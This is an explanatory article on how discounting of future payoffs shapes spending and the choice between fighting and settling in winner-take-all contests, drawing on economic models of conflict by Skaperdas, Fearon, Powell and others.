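# How discounting of future payoffs affects incentives to race in winner-take-all contests

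## How contests and discounting work

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize, and nobody gets those resources back. Examples include wars, lobbying campaigns, lawsuits and races to be first with an invention. A contest is winner-take-all when one side gets the whole prize. Discounting means giving a payoff less weight the later it arrives. It matters in contests where rivals spend resources now for a prize that may yield benefits for years. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about what happens when such rivals care more about the future.

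In the textbook account, patience supports cooperation. Rivals who expect to meet again risk retaliation later if they grab what they can now, and this risk deters them more the more they care about the future. Social scientists call the weight of future payoffs in present choices the shadow of the future. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó simulated such repeated encounters in a laboratory and found that a longer shadow significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour.

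Other work on conflict, however, suggests that patience can harm cooperation. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled a conflict over time in which waste increases as the agents put more weight on the future. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, showed that sufficiently patient adversaries may fight even when they could have settled. They describe this result as "in contrast, though not in contradiction" to the textbook argument that patience supports cooperation, since a loser who has dropped out of the game cannot punish anyone. If both the textbook argument and these conflict models are sound on their own assumptions, patience has no single effect, and its effect in a given contest depends on what a winner gets, how long it lasts, and whether the loser can come back.

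### Spending to win

A contest success function converts the rivals' efforts into their chances of winning. The most common one is the ratio rule. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x+y). A side that spends three times as much as its rival wins three times in four, and doubling both sides' spending leaves their chances unchanged. If neither side spends anything, each has an even chance.

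Suppose the prize is worth V to either side. The first rival's expected payoff is

V · x/(x+y) − x,

where the last term appears in full because the rival pays x whether it wins or loses. One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x+y)², so it pays to go on spending until V · y/(x+y)² equals 1. Equal rivals end up with equal outlays. Setting x = y reduces the condition to V/(4x) = 1, and each side spends V/4.

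Together, the two contestants spend half the value of the prize. Each has an expected net payoff of V/4, compared with V/2 if they had agreed to spend nothing and toss a coin. Each has an incentive to break such an agreement, because a contestant whose rival spends nothing can gain almost the entire prize with a tiny outlay.

As a rival spends more, a contestant's best reply is to spend more up to a point, then less, and eventually nothing. With a prize of 100, the best reply to a rival who spends 4 is to spend 16. The best reply to 16 is 24, and the best reply to 25 is 25, so the two sides settle at 25 each. Against a rival who spends 64, the best reply falls back to 16, and against one who spends 100, it is zero.

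Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give a more general version in which the outlays x and y are raised to the power m, so the first side wins with probability x^m/(x^m + y^m). When m is low, luck mostly decides the contest. For values of m up to 1, each side spends m/4 of the prize, or a quarter when m = 1. Total waste also rises with the number of rivals. With n equal contestants and m = 1, each spends (n−1)/n² of the prize, so three contestants together spend two thirds of it and ten spend nine tenths.

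The quarter is a benchmark rather than a measurement. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote, they knew of no empirical estimates of contest success functions for conflict. Other rules are also possible. If the odds depend on the difference between the two outlays instead of their ratio, the simple contest above has no equilibrium in which each side picks a definite amount.

In the conflict literature, this spending is called arming. It improves a party's chance in a contest and produces nothing else, and it can also shrink the prize. Garfinkel and Skaperdas analyze a case in which two identical sides fight over whatever they jointly produce with the resources they have not turned into arms. At m = 1, each side puts half its resources into arms and can expect half of what it would have had without conflict.

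In these calculations, rivals who care only about expected amounts spend the same whether one side takes the whole prize or the two divide it in proportion to their outlays, because they value an even chance of the whole prize the same as half of it for certain. This no longer holds if the rivals dislike risk. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) treat war as a lottery in which the winner takes the whole resource and the game ends. They note that a party with the usual degree of caution would rather receive a share p of the resource for certain than fight a costly war that it wins with probability p.

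### What the discount factor contains

The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. It lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means more patience. The discount rate, r, is related to it by δ = 1/(1+r), so a rate of 5% per period gives a factor of about 0.95, and a rate of about 11% gives 0.9. A payoff t periods away has weight δ^t. An income of v in every period, starting now and continuing forever, is worth v/(1−δ) today. That is 10v at δ = 0.9 and 100v at δ = 0.99, so when δ is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the value of a long-lasting income.

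The discount factor δ combines several reasons for giving future payoffs less weight. One is pure time preference, which means wanting a thing sooner simply because it is sooner. Another is that a firm may go bankrupt, or a government may fall, before the payoff arrives. The game itself may also stop, for instance because a new technology makes the prize worthless. When these risks are independent and constant, δ is the time-preference factor multiplied by the probability of avoiding each risk. For example, time preference at 5% a period, a 95% chance of surviving each period and a 95% chance that the prize still exists give a δ of about 0.86.

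For many purposes, only the product matters. Experimenters rely on this because they cannot make volunteers wait for years. Instead, they let chance decide after each round whether the game continues, and use the probability of another round, called the continuation probability, in place of δ. Dal Bó used a rule of this kind, and McBride and Skaperdas followed him.

But impatience is a trait of the player, whereas survival may depend on the contest. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the loser of an open conflict can never challenge the winner again, so survival is part of what the two sides are fighting over and should not be treated as a fixed background risk in δ. The effect of the game ending also depends on what stops. If payoffs stop, a prize that would have lasted loses value, just as it does under discounting. If the rivalry stops while the winner goes on collecting, the prize gains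 value because the winner no longer has to defend it.

### What counts as an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, it is a Nash equilibrium for each of the two players to spend V/4. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose strategies still form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each player's choice depends only on the current state of play, such as who is ahead, and not on how the players got there.

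Subgame perfection is the usual standard for contests that run over several periods. Garfinkel and Skaperdas apply it to a two-period model by working out what the rivals would do in the second period, then what they would do in the first, given that they anticipate the second. The Markov restriction is stronger and often yields a sharper prediction. For example, *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* (2020) models a series of battles under a ratio-type rule and finds a single Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which both players keep up some effort until the last battle.

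Looking only for Markov-perfect equilibria gives sharper predictions but excludes most of the textbook case for patience. That case depends on retaliation, which requires players to remember past behavior, and in these equilibria players respond only to the current state.

### A prize that lasts

Adding persistence extends the one-shot contest to a lasting prize. Persistence, written ρ, is the probability that a winner's advantage survives into the next period. The winner of a contest earns v immediately. In the next period, it keeps its position with probability ρ and earns v again without competing. Otherwise, its advantage ends and the two rivals compete again on equal terms. The loser earns nothing until that new contest.

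What a rival will spend depends on D, the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing. Winning brings v today. Tomorrow, with probability ρ, the winner is still ahead and the gap is again D; with probability 1−ρ both rivals are back on level terms and the gap is zero. So

D = v + δρD, which gives D = v/(1−δρ).

Each contest is then a one-shot contest for a prize of D, and each rival spends D/4. Aidt and Hillman (2008) derived the same gap in *Enduring Rents* for a government privilege, such as a monopoly licence, that the holder may later have to win again. The table applies the formula to a few hypothetical values.

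| Spending by each rival, per contest | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.5 | 0.25v | 0.33v | 0.45v | 0.50v |
| δ = 0.9 | 0.25v | 0.45v | 1.32v | 2.50v |
| δ = 0.99 | 0.25v | 0.50v | 2.29v | 25.00v |

When nothing carries over from one period to the next (ρ = 0), patience has no effect on spending, because winning this year does not help a rival next year. When a win lasts forever (ρ = 1), raising patience (δ) from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies spending by ten. At ρ = 0.5, the same change raises it by only about a tenth. Patience and persistence enter the formula only as the product δρ, so increasing one has less effect when the other is small.

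The same point holds in continuous time. If a lead erodes at rate μ, the gap becomes v/(r+μ). When leads erode much faster than the rivals discount, even a large change in r barely changes r+μ.

Secure positions raise spending per contest but also make contests rarer, so total spending need not be higher. At δ = 0.9, each rival spends 0.25v in every period if ρ = 0, and 2.5v once if ρ = 1. Either way, the present value of the two rivals' expected spending is 5v. Aidt and Hillman proved a result of this kind for contests that use up the full value of the prize, and they point out that the share used up doesn't depend on persistence whenever spending is proportional to what is at stake, as it is here. Persistence does affect timing, because more of the waste occurs in the first contest when the prize lasts longer.

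That neutrality depends on a new contest following as soon as a position lapses. Aidt and Hillman also consider prizes that may disappear when the holder loses them. The gap between winner and loser stays the same because the disappearance reduces both their payoffs equally, but later contests never take place. With δ = 0.9 and a 50% chance of keeping the prize each period, permanently abolishing the prize when it first lapses saves roughly four fifths of the total expected cost.

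The formula also assumes that every new contest is even. Stephan and Ursprung (2008), in *The Social Cost of Rent Seeking When Victories are Potentially Transient*, study a lopsided case in which one side's defeat is permanent, while the other side's defeat only leads to another contest. The two sides then have different amounts at stake, so D/4 cannot describe them both. The baseline also assumes that the rivals cannot punish each other or bargain.

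So far the winner has collected its first payoff in the period of the contest itself. If the payoffs begin T periods later, the value of the prize is multiplied by δ^T, and spending falls in the same proportion. At δ = 0.9, a permanent prize is worth 10v if it starts now and about 3.5v if it starts in ten periods, so each rival spends about 0.87v instead of 2.5v. Discounting reduces the prize both for the delay before it begins and for the time over which it pays out. Raising δ to 0.95 doubles the value of the permanent stream and raises the weight on a ten-period delay from 0.35 to 0.60, so each rival's spending more than triples, to about 3v. With a delay, patience matters even at ρ = 0. For a single payoff of v ten periods away, each rival spends about 0.09v at δ = 0.9 and 0.15v at δ = 0.95.

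## The view that patience restrains rivals

The textbook argument that patience restrains rivals relies on the threat of later retaliation. Axelrod (1984) gave the best-known account of it in *The evolution of cooperation*. In his computer tournaments of a repeated game, a simple strategy called tit for tat did well. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Axelrod (2000) attributes the incentive to cooperate to the players not knowing when the game will end. If they knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, and then in the round before, and so on back to the start.

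The argument works without trust between the players or an authority above them, which made it attractive to scholars of international relations. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon describes cooperation theory, a body of work on how states might cooperate over trade, arms control or the environment without a government over them.

### Cooperating until the first cheat

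The underlying game has four payoffs. A player who cheats while the other cooperates gets T, the temptation. Each player gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both cheat. A player who cooperates while the other cheats gets S, the sucker's payoff. T is the largest, followed by R, P and S, so in a single round each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does.

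Now suppose that the game repeats and each player uses a strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other side cheats, then cheat forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns R in every period, which is worth R/(1−δ) today. A player who cheats earns T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ and rearranging gives

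δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or one half. A bigger temptation raises the threshold, and a harsher punishment lowers it. S doesn't affect the threshold because a player who follows the strategy never expects to receive it.

Tit for tat is forgiving, so it must also withstand a player who alternates between cheating and cooperating, collecting T, S, T, S and so on. Alternating is no better than constant cooperation if δ is at least (T−R)/(R−S), which is two thirds with the same payoffs. Axelrod proved that tit for tat is stable only when the weight on the future is large enough, and that the critical value depends on all four payoffs.

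These results are versions of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the original version in the 1950s before anyone had published it. If the players are patient enough, an equilibrium of the repeated game can give them virtually any feasible average payoffs, provided each player gets more than the worst the others could force on it. James Friedman proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibria in 1971. Grim trigger is subgame-perfect in the game above, because once both sides expect cheating forever, neither gains by cooperating alone.

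### Two unarmed rivals

The same reasoning applies to the contest for a prize of v in each period. Suppose two rivals stay unarmed and split the prize, so that each gets v/2. If one of them secretly arms, even slightly, it takes the whole of v that period. From then on they fight the one-shot contest every period, and each nets v/4. So T is v, R is v/2 and P is v/4, and restraint requires

δ ≥ (v − v/2)/(v − v/4) = 2/3.

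This condition is easy to meet. A δ of two thirds corresponds to a discount rate of 50% per period, and few governments or established firms can be that impatient from one year to the next. The response can also be slow. If the victim takes L periods to arm, the cheat collects v in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^L ≥ 2/3. At δ = 0.95 a year, a response that arrives after seven years still deters cheating. The strongest case for the view that patience restrains rivals is that the sharing arrangement saves half the prize in every period, and a rival with ordinary patience would not give that up for a single windfall.

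Harsher punishments can lower the threshold further. Suppose that after one side cheats, each side spends the full v on arms for one period before they return to sharing, and that the punishment restarts if either side fails to spend v. At δ = 1/2, a cheater gains v and then faces a future worth zero, while sharing forever is also worth v, so cheating brings no advantage. No punishment can lower the threshold below one half, because a rival can always stop spending and accept zero.

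Tit for tat fails to deter cheating in this contest at any δ below 1, because a single period of retaliation is too mild a punishment. After one side cheats, the two take turns seizing the prize. Each gets v every second period, which is as much in total as sharing it, but the cheater gets it first and so gains from discounting.

### Agreement, detection and forgiveness

Patience makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fighting the one-shot contest in every period is also an equilibrium, however patient the rivals are, since neither gains by disarming alone. They may also disagree about which restraint to adopt. With the same punishment, a 60–40 split holds only if δ is at least 0.8, because the side with less has more to gain from cheating, and a 70–30 split needs about 0.93. Very patient rivals can therefore sustain many divisions, and they have more reason to hold out for a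 good one. An extra tenth of v in every period is worth v at δ = 0.9 and 10v at δ = 0.99, so a rival might put up with a long and damaging deadlock to get it.

One reply is that relative strength may determine the terms of peace. Baliga and Sjöström show that if both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first, a division in proportion to military strength is self-enforcing, because each side prefers its share to a costly war. Peace then requires neither a treaty nor patience. But if each side has private information about its own strength, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. Weak parties would claim to be strong, and the only way to discourage them is to attach some risk of war to a larger share.

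Retaliation also depends on seeing what the other side did. Suppose rivals always detect cheating, but in each period there is a probability e that they wrongly conclude somebody has cheated. Under grim trigger, that mistake ends the truce for good. The condition becomes δ(1−e) ≥ 2/3, so a 5% chance of a false alarm raises the required δ only from 0.67 to 0.70. The more serious effect is that the truce now lasts only twenty periods on average. Rivals can limit this damage by using temporary punishments, but if the punishment is too mild, sustaining the truce requires more patience.

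Fear can break restraint, as false alarms do, even when nobody has misread a rival's actions. Baliga and Sjöström describe a "Hobbesian trap" in which striking first brings an advantage and each side has a small chance of being a committed aggressor. Players who would lose little by attacking do so in case the other is an aggressor. Players who would lose somewhat more then attack for fear of them, and under some assumptions the fear spreads until everyone attacks, though these players would all have preferred peace. Promising to retaliate later does little for a player who expects to lose everything in the first strike.

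Another objection is that rivals may not carry out the punishment. After one side cheats, both would gain by going back to sharing, which gives each v/2, instead of fighting, which gives each v/4. If both foresee this, the threat does not deter cheating. A punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness avoids this problem. For example, the cheat could disarm and collect nothing for two periods while the victim spends v/4 on arms and takes the prize, after which they share again. The victim nets 3v/4 in each of those periods, more than the v/2 from forgiving. The cheat accepts these terms if δ is at least about 0.71, because refusing them restarts the two periods. Restraint therefore requires slightly more patience when rivals can renegotiate.

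### When the cheated side may not survive

All of these punishments assume that the victim is still there to inflict them. Suppose instead that a cheat wins permanently with probability q. The victim then disappears, and the winner collects v in every later period with no need for arms. With probability 1−q the victim survives, and the two fight for v/4 each from then on. Putting everything in per-period terms, restraint is worth v/2 and cheating is worth

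(1−δ)v + δ[qv + (1−q)v/4].

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when δ(1−q) ≥ 2/3, or equivalently q ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ). The chance of permanent victory makes later retaliation count for less, just as a false alarm does. The table gives the highest q at which restraint still holds. The second row assumes the strongest possible punishment, in which a cheat whose victim survives earns nothing afterward.

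| Highest q that still allows restraint | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors fight for v/4 each | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cheat earns nothing if the victim survives | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Patience still helps in this setting, since a rival with δ = 0.9 resists temptations that would sway one with δ = 0.7. But with contest-level punishment, no amount of patience restrains a rival who has more than a one-in-three chance of winning permanently, because a patient rival gives as much weight to permanent victory as to permanent retaliation.

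Defenders of the standard view can answer that q is partly a matter of choice. If a dispute can be broken into small steps, a cheat gains little before the other side reacts. A rival who can grab only an extra tenth of v before the contest begins will hold back if δ is at least 0.29, and a small grab is less likely to finish off the victim. Baliga and Sjöström report a related result for a government facing rebels who grow stronger with every concession. If strength rises smoothly with wealth and the rebels can at least make short-term commitments, a series of short peace deals may avoid a war that a single large transfer would cause. This reply is weakest where one breakthrough or battle decides the contest.

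### Deterrence between armed states

Rivals can also lower q by arming, so that an attack would probably fail. They can then still show restraint by limiting their arms, though not by giving them up. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in successive periods how much to arm and whether to attack. The states can use arms to deter attack and to take territory, and arms also influence how they settle other disputes. They can cooperate by limiting their military competition, but only down to the level of arms set by what Fearon calls the war constraint. Below that level, attacking becomes more attractive than living in peace.

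The more a state spends on arms to deter its rival, the less it values the status quo, so the rival must arm more to keep it from attacking. Peace is therefore costly even between states that know each other's aims, whereas the usual explanation of the security dilemma is uncertainty about whether the other side wants territory.

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extend Fearon's model to states that put some weight on the present, and work out what happens under both war and peace. In their model, war eliminates the loser, and the winner takes the disputed issues and the loser's territory and never needs arms again. Each side starts with resources of 1 per period, and its chance of winning follows a version of the ratio rule in which an attacker's arms may count for more or less than a defender's.

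When war is the equilibrium, discounting the future limits how much the states arm. If attack and defence are equally strong, each side would like to spend a quarter of the present value of winning, as in the one-shot contest. For states that discount heavily, this is only a fraction of their resources. As the discount factor δ approaches 1, the present value of victory grows without limit and each side spends everything it has, unless war is so destructive that even certain victory would not be worth the destruction. Bressler and colleagues describe war between states that discount heavily as less total than war between patient ones.

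The offence-defence balance changes this by altering the value of an extra unit of arms. Arms matter most when attack and defence are evenly matched. If attackers need three times the defender's arms for an even chance, each side's preferred spending falls from 25% to about 19% of the value of winning. When attackers have a large advantage, who strikes first matters more than who has the larger army, so arms spending in war also falls. In peacetime, by contrast, any shift toward offence raises the arms each side needs for deterrence. Bressler and colleagues conclude that states do best when defence is strong, worst when neither offence nor defence dominates, and somewhat better when offence is so strong that wars are short and decisive. In the version of their model where the cost of war depends on how long it lasts, this U-shape holds for any degree of patience, provided that victory is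 worth its cost.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) illustrates the argument with Napoleon, who invaded Austria with 210,000 men and Prussia with 160,000, where good roads and rich farmland favoured a fast attack, but assembled 685,000 for Russia, which lacked those advantages. Its example of a peace that became too expensive to keep is Germany's rearmament, which raised military spending from 1% of national product in 1933 to 20% by 1938. These cases fit the model, but they do not test what it implies about patience, since nobody measured how heavily these leaders discounted the future. Russia was also a larger opponent than Prussia, which would by itself justify a larger army. The paper had not been peer reviewed when this second version appeared as a preprint.

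Their war constraint also shows what patience does to peace itself. Take the case where attack and defence are equally strong. Let the disputed issues be worth 0.4 per period, split equally in peace, and let the loser's territory be worth another 0.4 per period to the winner from the next period on. War costs the winner 0.4 in every period. These numbers are hypothetical. If both sides keep arms of b, peace is worth

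(1.2 − b)/(1−δ)

to each of them. A side that arms to level a and attacks can expect

1 − a + [a/(a+b)] · 1.4δ/(1−δ).

Peace holds if no choice of a makes the second amount larger than the first. When δ is below 0.5, the rivals need no arms, because conquering even a defenceless neighbour would not be worthwhile. At δ = 0.7, each must spend about 0.7% of its resources on deterrence, rising to 2.5% at 0.8 and about 9% at 0.86. Above roughly 0.86, no level of arms keeps the peace.

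In this example, greater patience first makes peace more expensive to maintain and then makes it impossible, the opposite of its effect on two unarmed rivals who could always retaliate. An attacker pays for its arms once but benefits forever from eliminating its rival and no longer spending on deterrence, so more patient states give these lasting gains more weight relative to the one-time expense. If anything, the example understates this effect, because it follows Bressler and colleagues in treating the losses from war as recurring in every period. If the winner instead bore those losses only once, very patient states would give them almost no weight.

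## The view that patience makes rivals arm and fight

Economists of conflict claim that patient rivals spend more on arms. They also claim that patient rivals are more likely to choose open conflict over armed peace. Open conflict has an uncertain winner and causes some destruction. In armed peace, the rivals divide the prize without fighting but keep paying for arms. Skaperdas, in *Warlord Competition*, makes both claims about contests in which the winner gains a long-lasting advantage. Either claim can hold without the other. Two states can arm against each other for decades and never go to war, and patience can make war more attractive without changing how much they would arm for it.

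### Patience and spending on arms

In the 1996 model by Skaperdas and Syropoulos, waste rises with patience, the rivals' initial resources, the rate at which those resources can grow, and the effectiveness of arms. Faster growth makes a lasting advantage worth more, much as patience does, because there will be more to own later.

A two-period example from the 2007 survey by Garfinkel and Skaperdas illustrates the effect. Two rivals fight once over a resource that yields 100 in each period. War permanently destroys a fifth of it and the loser drops out, so the winner collects 80 in each period. If the rivals care only about the present, the stake is 80 and each spends a quarter of it, or 20, on arms. If they value the second period as much as the first, the stake is 160 and each spends 40.

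In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell (1993) models two states that decide in each period how much to spend on military power, how much to spend on things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. Powell gives conditions for an equilibrium in which neither attacks. To keep the peace, each state needs enough arms to make conquest unattractive to the other. As in the model by Bressler and colleagues, that takes more arms when the rival is more patient.

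In Powell's model, states can keep paying for arms indefinitely without fighting, so higher arms spending alone does not show that patience makes rivals fight. Showing that requires comparing the value of continued armed peace with the value of war.

### A model in which patience leads to war

In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) argued that two rivals might fight even if they understand each other perfectly and would both gain from settling today. They reasoned that a settlement divides what is available now, whereas a war may give one side a permanent advantage.

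The model has two periods. Each side divides its resources between guns and butter, where butter stands for everything useful. The two sides' butter forms a common pool, which they can fight over or divide. Guns determine the odds of winning by the ratio rule. If the sides fight, the winner takes the share φ of the butter that survives. If they settle, each side gets what it could expect from fighting plus half of the butter that fighting would have destroyed.

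Suppose first that there is only one period and each side has resources of 100. If both sides have g guns, an extra gun raises its owner's share of the butter by φ/(4g). It also reduces the pool by one unit, of which the owner would have received half. The pool is 200 − 2g, so each side keeps arming until

φ(200 − 2g)/(4g) = 1/2, which gives g = 100φ/(1+φ).

At φ = 0.7, if the two sides expect to settle, each builds about 41 guns and ends up with 59 units of butter. If they expected to fight, each would build 50 guns whatever φ is, because destruction reduces the gain from an extra gun and the loss from making less butter in the same proportion. Together they would produce 100 units of butter, of which 70 would survive, so each could expect 35. With no future to consider, both sides prefer to settle.

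Each side begins the second period with resources equal to γ times its payoff from the first. A γ above 1 can represent growth, or a future that is longer than the present. If the sides fought in the first period, the loser has nothing and disappears, so the winner needs no guns. If they settled, they arm and settle again, because fighting can no longer win them a later advantage.

Let Y be the butter produced in the first period. After a settlement, the two sides start the second period with γY between them. Following the one-period calculation, each spends a fraction φ/(1+φ) of the average holding on guns and keeps γY/[2(1+φ)]. The guns from the first period are already paid for when the sides decide whether to fight, so the remaining value of settlement to each side is

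Y/2 + γY/[2(1+φ)].

Fighting gives each an even chance of φY now and γφY later, with an expected value of

φY/2 + γφY/2.

Dividing both expressions by Y/2 gives the condition for war:

φ(1+γ) > 1 + γ/(1+φ).

The table shows the share of butter that must survive for war to be worthwhile, and how much each side arms in the first period when φ = 0.7.

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
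| Critical φ, above which the sides fight | 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Guns per side at φ = 0.7 | 41 | 47 | 49 | 50 (war) |

When there is no future, the sides settle even if war would destroy very little. At γ = 1, they fight if war would destroy less than about 22% of the butter, and at γ = 4, if it would destroy less than about 32%. This threshold keeps rising with γ but never exceeds about 38%, so in this version of the model a war that destroys two fifths of the butter is never worthwhile, however important the future is.

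If the sides discount second-period payoffs by δ, the product δγ replaces γ throughout the condition. For example, when γ = 1 and φ = 0.8, the sides settle if δ is below about 0.82 and fight if it is above. In the repeated contest between unarmed rivals, by contrast, a δ above two thirds made restraint possible.

The payoffs at δ = 1 explain why. When φ = 0.8 and γ = 1, each side builds 50 guns in the first period, leaving 100 units of butter. If they settle, each gets 50 in the first period and 50 in the second, when it spends 22 on guns and keeps 28, for a total of 78. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner gets 80 in each period, so each side's expected total is 80. Compared with settling, fighting lowers each side's expected payoff by 10 in the first period and raises it by 12 in the second.

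Patience also increases arming under a settlement. In the first period, each rival's bargaining position depends on what it could expect from war, including the second-period rewards of winning. If A is the left side of the war condition and B is the right side, each rival builds 100A/(A+B) guns under settlement. At φ = 0.7, the number rises from 41 when γ = 0 to 47 when γ = 1. It reaches 50 when A equals B, the point at which war becomes as attractive as settlement.

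Arming for war stays at 50 throughout, whereas it doubled in the contest over a fixed resource. In the guns-and-butter model, a gun reduces the butter available now and the resources that grow out of it, so valuing the future more increases both the benefit of a gun and the loss from making it. How patience affects arming for war therefore depends on whether guns use up what the rivals are fighting over.

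### The price of peace

War can be worthwhile in this model because victory ends the cost of arming. Suppose that peace in the second period required each side to spend a fraction a of its resources on guns. The condition for war would then be

φ(1+γ) > 1 + γ(1−a).

If a is zero, the condition reduces to φ > 1, which a destructive war can never satisfy. Two equal rivals who cared only about expected amounts would then have no reason to fight such a war, however patient they were, because an even chance of taking the whole prize forever is worth no more than half of it for certain. In the example with φ = 0.8, however, a is about 44%, and a winner saves that expense.

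Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the same mechanism in general terms. Many models of war leave out the cost of acquiring military power. In models that include it, a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than the state expects to lose by trying to eliminate the threat.

The result does not depend on the details of the guns-and-butter model. In the survey version with a fixed resource, Garfinkel and Skaperdas use an explicit discount factor and allow the effectiveness of arms, m, to vary. The two sides fight when

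φ > (1+δ)/(1 + δ + δm/2).

At m = 1, the critical φ falls from 0.86 when δ = 0.5 to 0.80 when δ = 1. At m = 0.5, where luck matters more, it is 0.89 even when δ = 1. When arms are less effective, the rivals build fewer of them in peacetime, so winning saves less arms spending.

Rivals have less reason to fight when peace requires less spending on arms, and that spending depends partly on how they bargain. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, compares rules for dividing a fixed prize. If the rivals divide it according to their chances of winning a war, each spends a quarter of the prize's value on arms. If they divide it equally regardless of what arms they hold, neither spends anything. If they split the surplus from avoiding war, they spend an amount between these two, and they spend less when war is more destructive. Skaperdas concludes that norms against using threats can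 make both sides richer without changing the balance of power between them.

The effect of patience also depends on how long weapons last. Fearon (2011), in *Arming and Arms Races*, points out that arms do not accumulate over several periods in Powell's 1993 model. When they do accumulate, two equal states may arm until one more period of arming would not give either enough advantage to attack, and then stop. If those weapons are cheap to maintain, the states have already paid most of the cost of peace by then, so victory would save them much less. Patient rivals have a stronger reason to fight when they can protect a prize only through continual new spending.

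Attitudes to risk are a bigger difficulty. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that both sides care only about expected amounts, even though the loser gets nothing. The result changes if each side values its butter in each period by its square root, so that four times as much butter is only twice as good. If both sides arm as before, no amount of patience then makes war better than settlement, even if war destroys nothing. The winner's savings on arms no longer make up for the even chance of getting nothing in both periods.

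Skaperdas himself lists dislike of risk among the main reasons to settle, and he knows of no evidence that leaders who decide on war dislike risk less than other people. The model may therefore fit better where decision makers do not bear the full loss of defeat, as when a firm's owners have spread their wealth over many investments. McBride and Skaperdas later tested the basic prediction on volunteers in a laboratory, but rivals deciding the fate of their countries may be far more cautious than those volunteers.

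### Fighting before power shifts

Patience can also encourage war for reasons unrelated to the cost of arms. A state that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning, because it can't trust its rival to honor today's bargain once the rival is stronger. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon traced preventive war, among other cases, to commitment problems, in which an agreement would benefit both sides but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

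Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 per period, and war would permanently destroy a tenth of it. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.6, but from the next period on with probability only 0.4. The rising state will then have no reason to give it more than it could win by fighting, which is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 per period. Even if the rising state hands over the whole prize today, peace is worth only

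1 + 0.36δ/(1−δ)

to the declining state. War today is worth 0.54/(1−δ), which is more if δ is above about 0.72.

A patient declining state gives so much weight to its permanent loss that nothing the rising state can offer today would make up for it, whereas a less patient one would accept the whole prize now and poorer terms later. The rising state would like to promise more in later periods, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it is strong.

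The problem is less severe if power shifts slowly. When the declining state's chance of winning falls by only 0.02 per period, the first step leads to war only if δ is above about 0.96. Powell shows that large, rapid shifts of power underlie two other commitment problems. One arises when striking first gives an advantage, and the other when a concession, such as strategic territory, makes its recipient stronger in later bargaining. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) had already identified a common mechanism in studies of revolutions, civil wars and high public debt, and expressed it as a general condition for inefficient conflict.

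The declining state's bargaining power after the shift also affects how much patience matters. The example assumes that the rising state keeps all of the saving from avoiding a later war. If the two states split that saving equally, the declining state gets 0.41 per period instead of 0.36, and δ must be above 0.78 for it to attack. Very patient states would then accept a small decline without fighting, because their share of the saving would make up for it.

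Preventive war requires an expected shift in power and can occur even if arms are free, whereas the war in the guns-and-butter model can occur between equals who expect to remain equal, but only if peace is costly. This difference matters when explaining which side attacks. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the models in Fearon's 1995 article and Powell's 2006 article predict that rising states will avoid war so that their power can keep growing. They cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as important cases of weak and rising states that went to war anyway. A wish to escape the cost of armed peace could in principle lead a rising state to attack, but these cases alone do not establish that it motivated Germany or Japan.

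Both explanations are alternatives to the view that wars happen because rivals misjudge each other's strength or resolve. Powell argues that this view does not easily explain wars that continue after the rivals have learned a great deal about each other. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. He also points to Britain in 1939, which became more willing to fight as it grew surer of Hitler's aims. In the usual models of mistaken beliefs, a state that learned exactly what its opponent would accept would always rather offer it than fight.

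Skaperdas makes a similar point about the end of the Second World War. The Allies knew that Germany and Japan were losing, yet they pressed for total defeat instead of settling on favorable terms. He attributes this to their wanting to prevent any comeback and secure their own positions after the war. The example fits the idea that lasting victory has special value, but it shows little about how much patience mattered, because the Allies' distrust of the governments they were fighting would have made a settlement unattractive even over a much shorter horizon.

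### Whether rivals could agree to limit arms

The main objection to the guns-and-butter result is that the rivals could agree not to arm. An enforceable long-term treaty would remove the expense that makes war worthwhile and leave both sides better off than if they fought. On this view, war happens because the rivals lack such a treaty, and patience only makes that lack more damaging.

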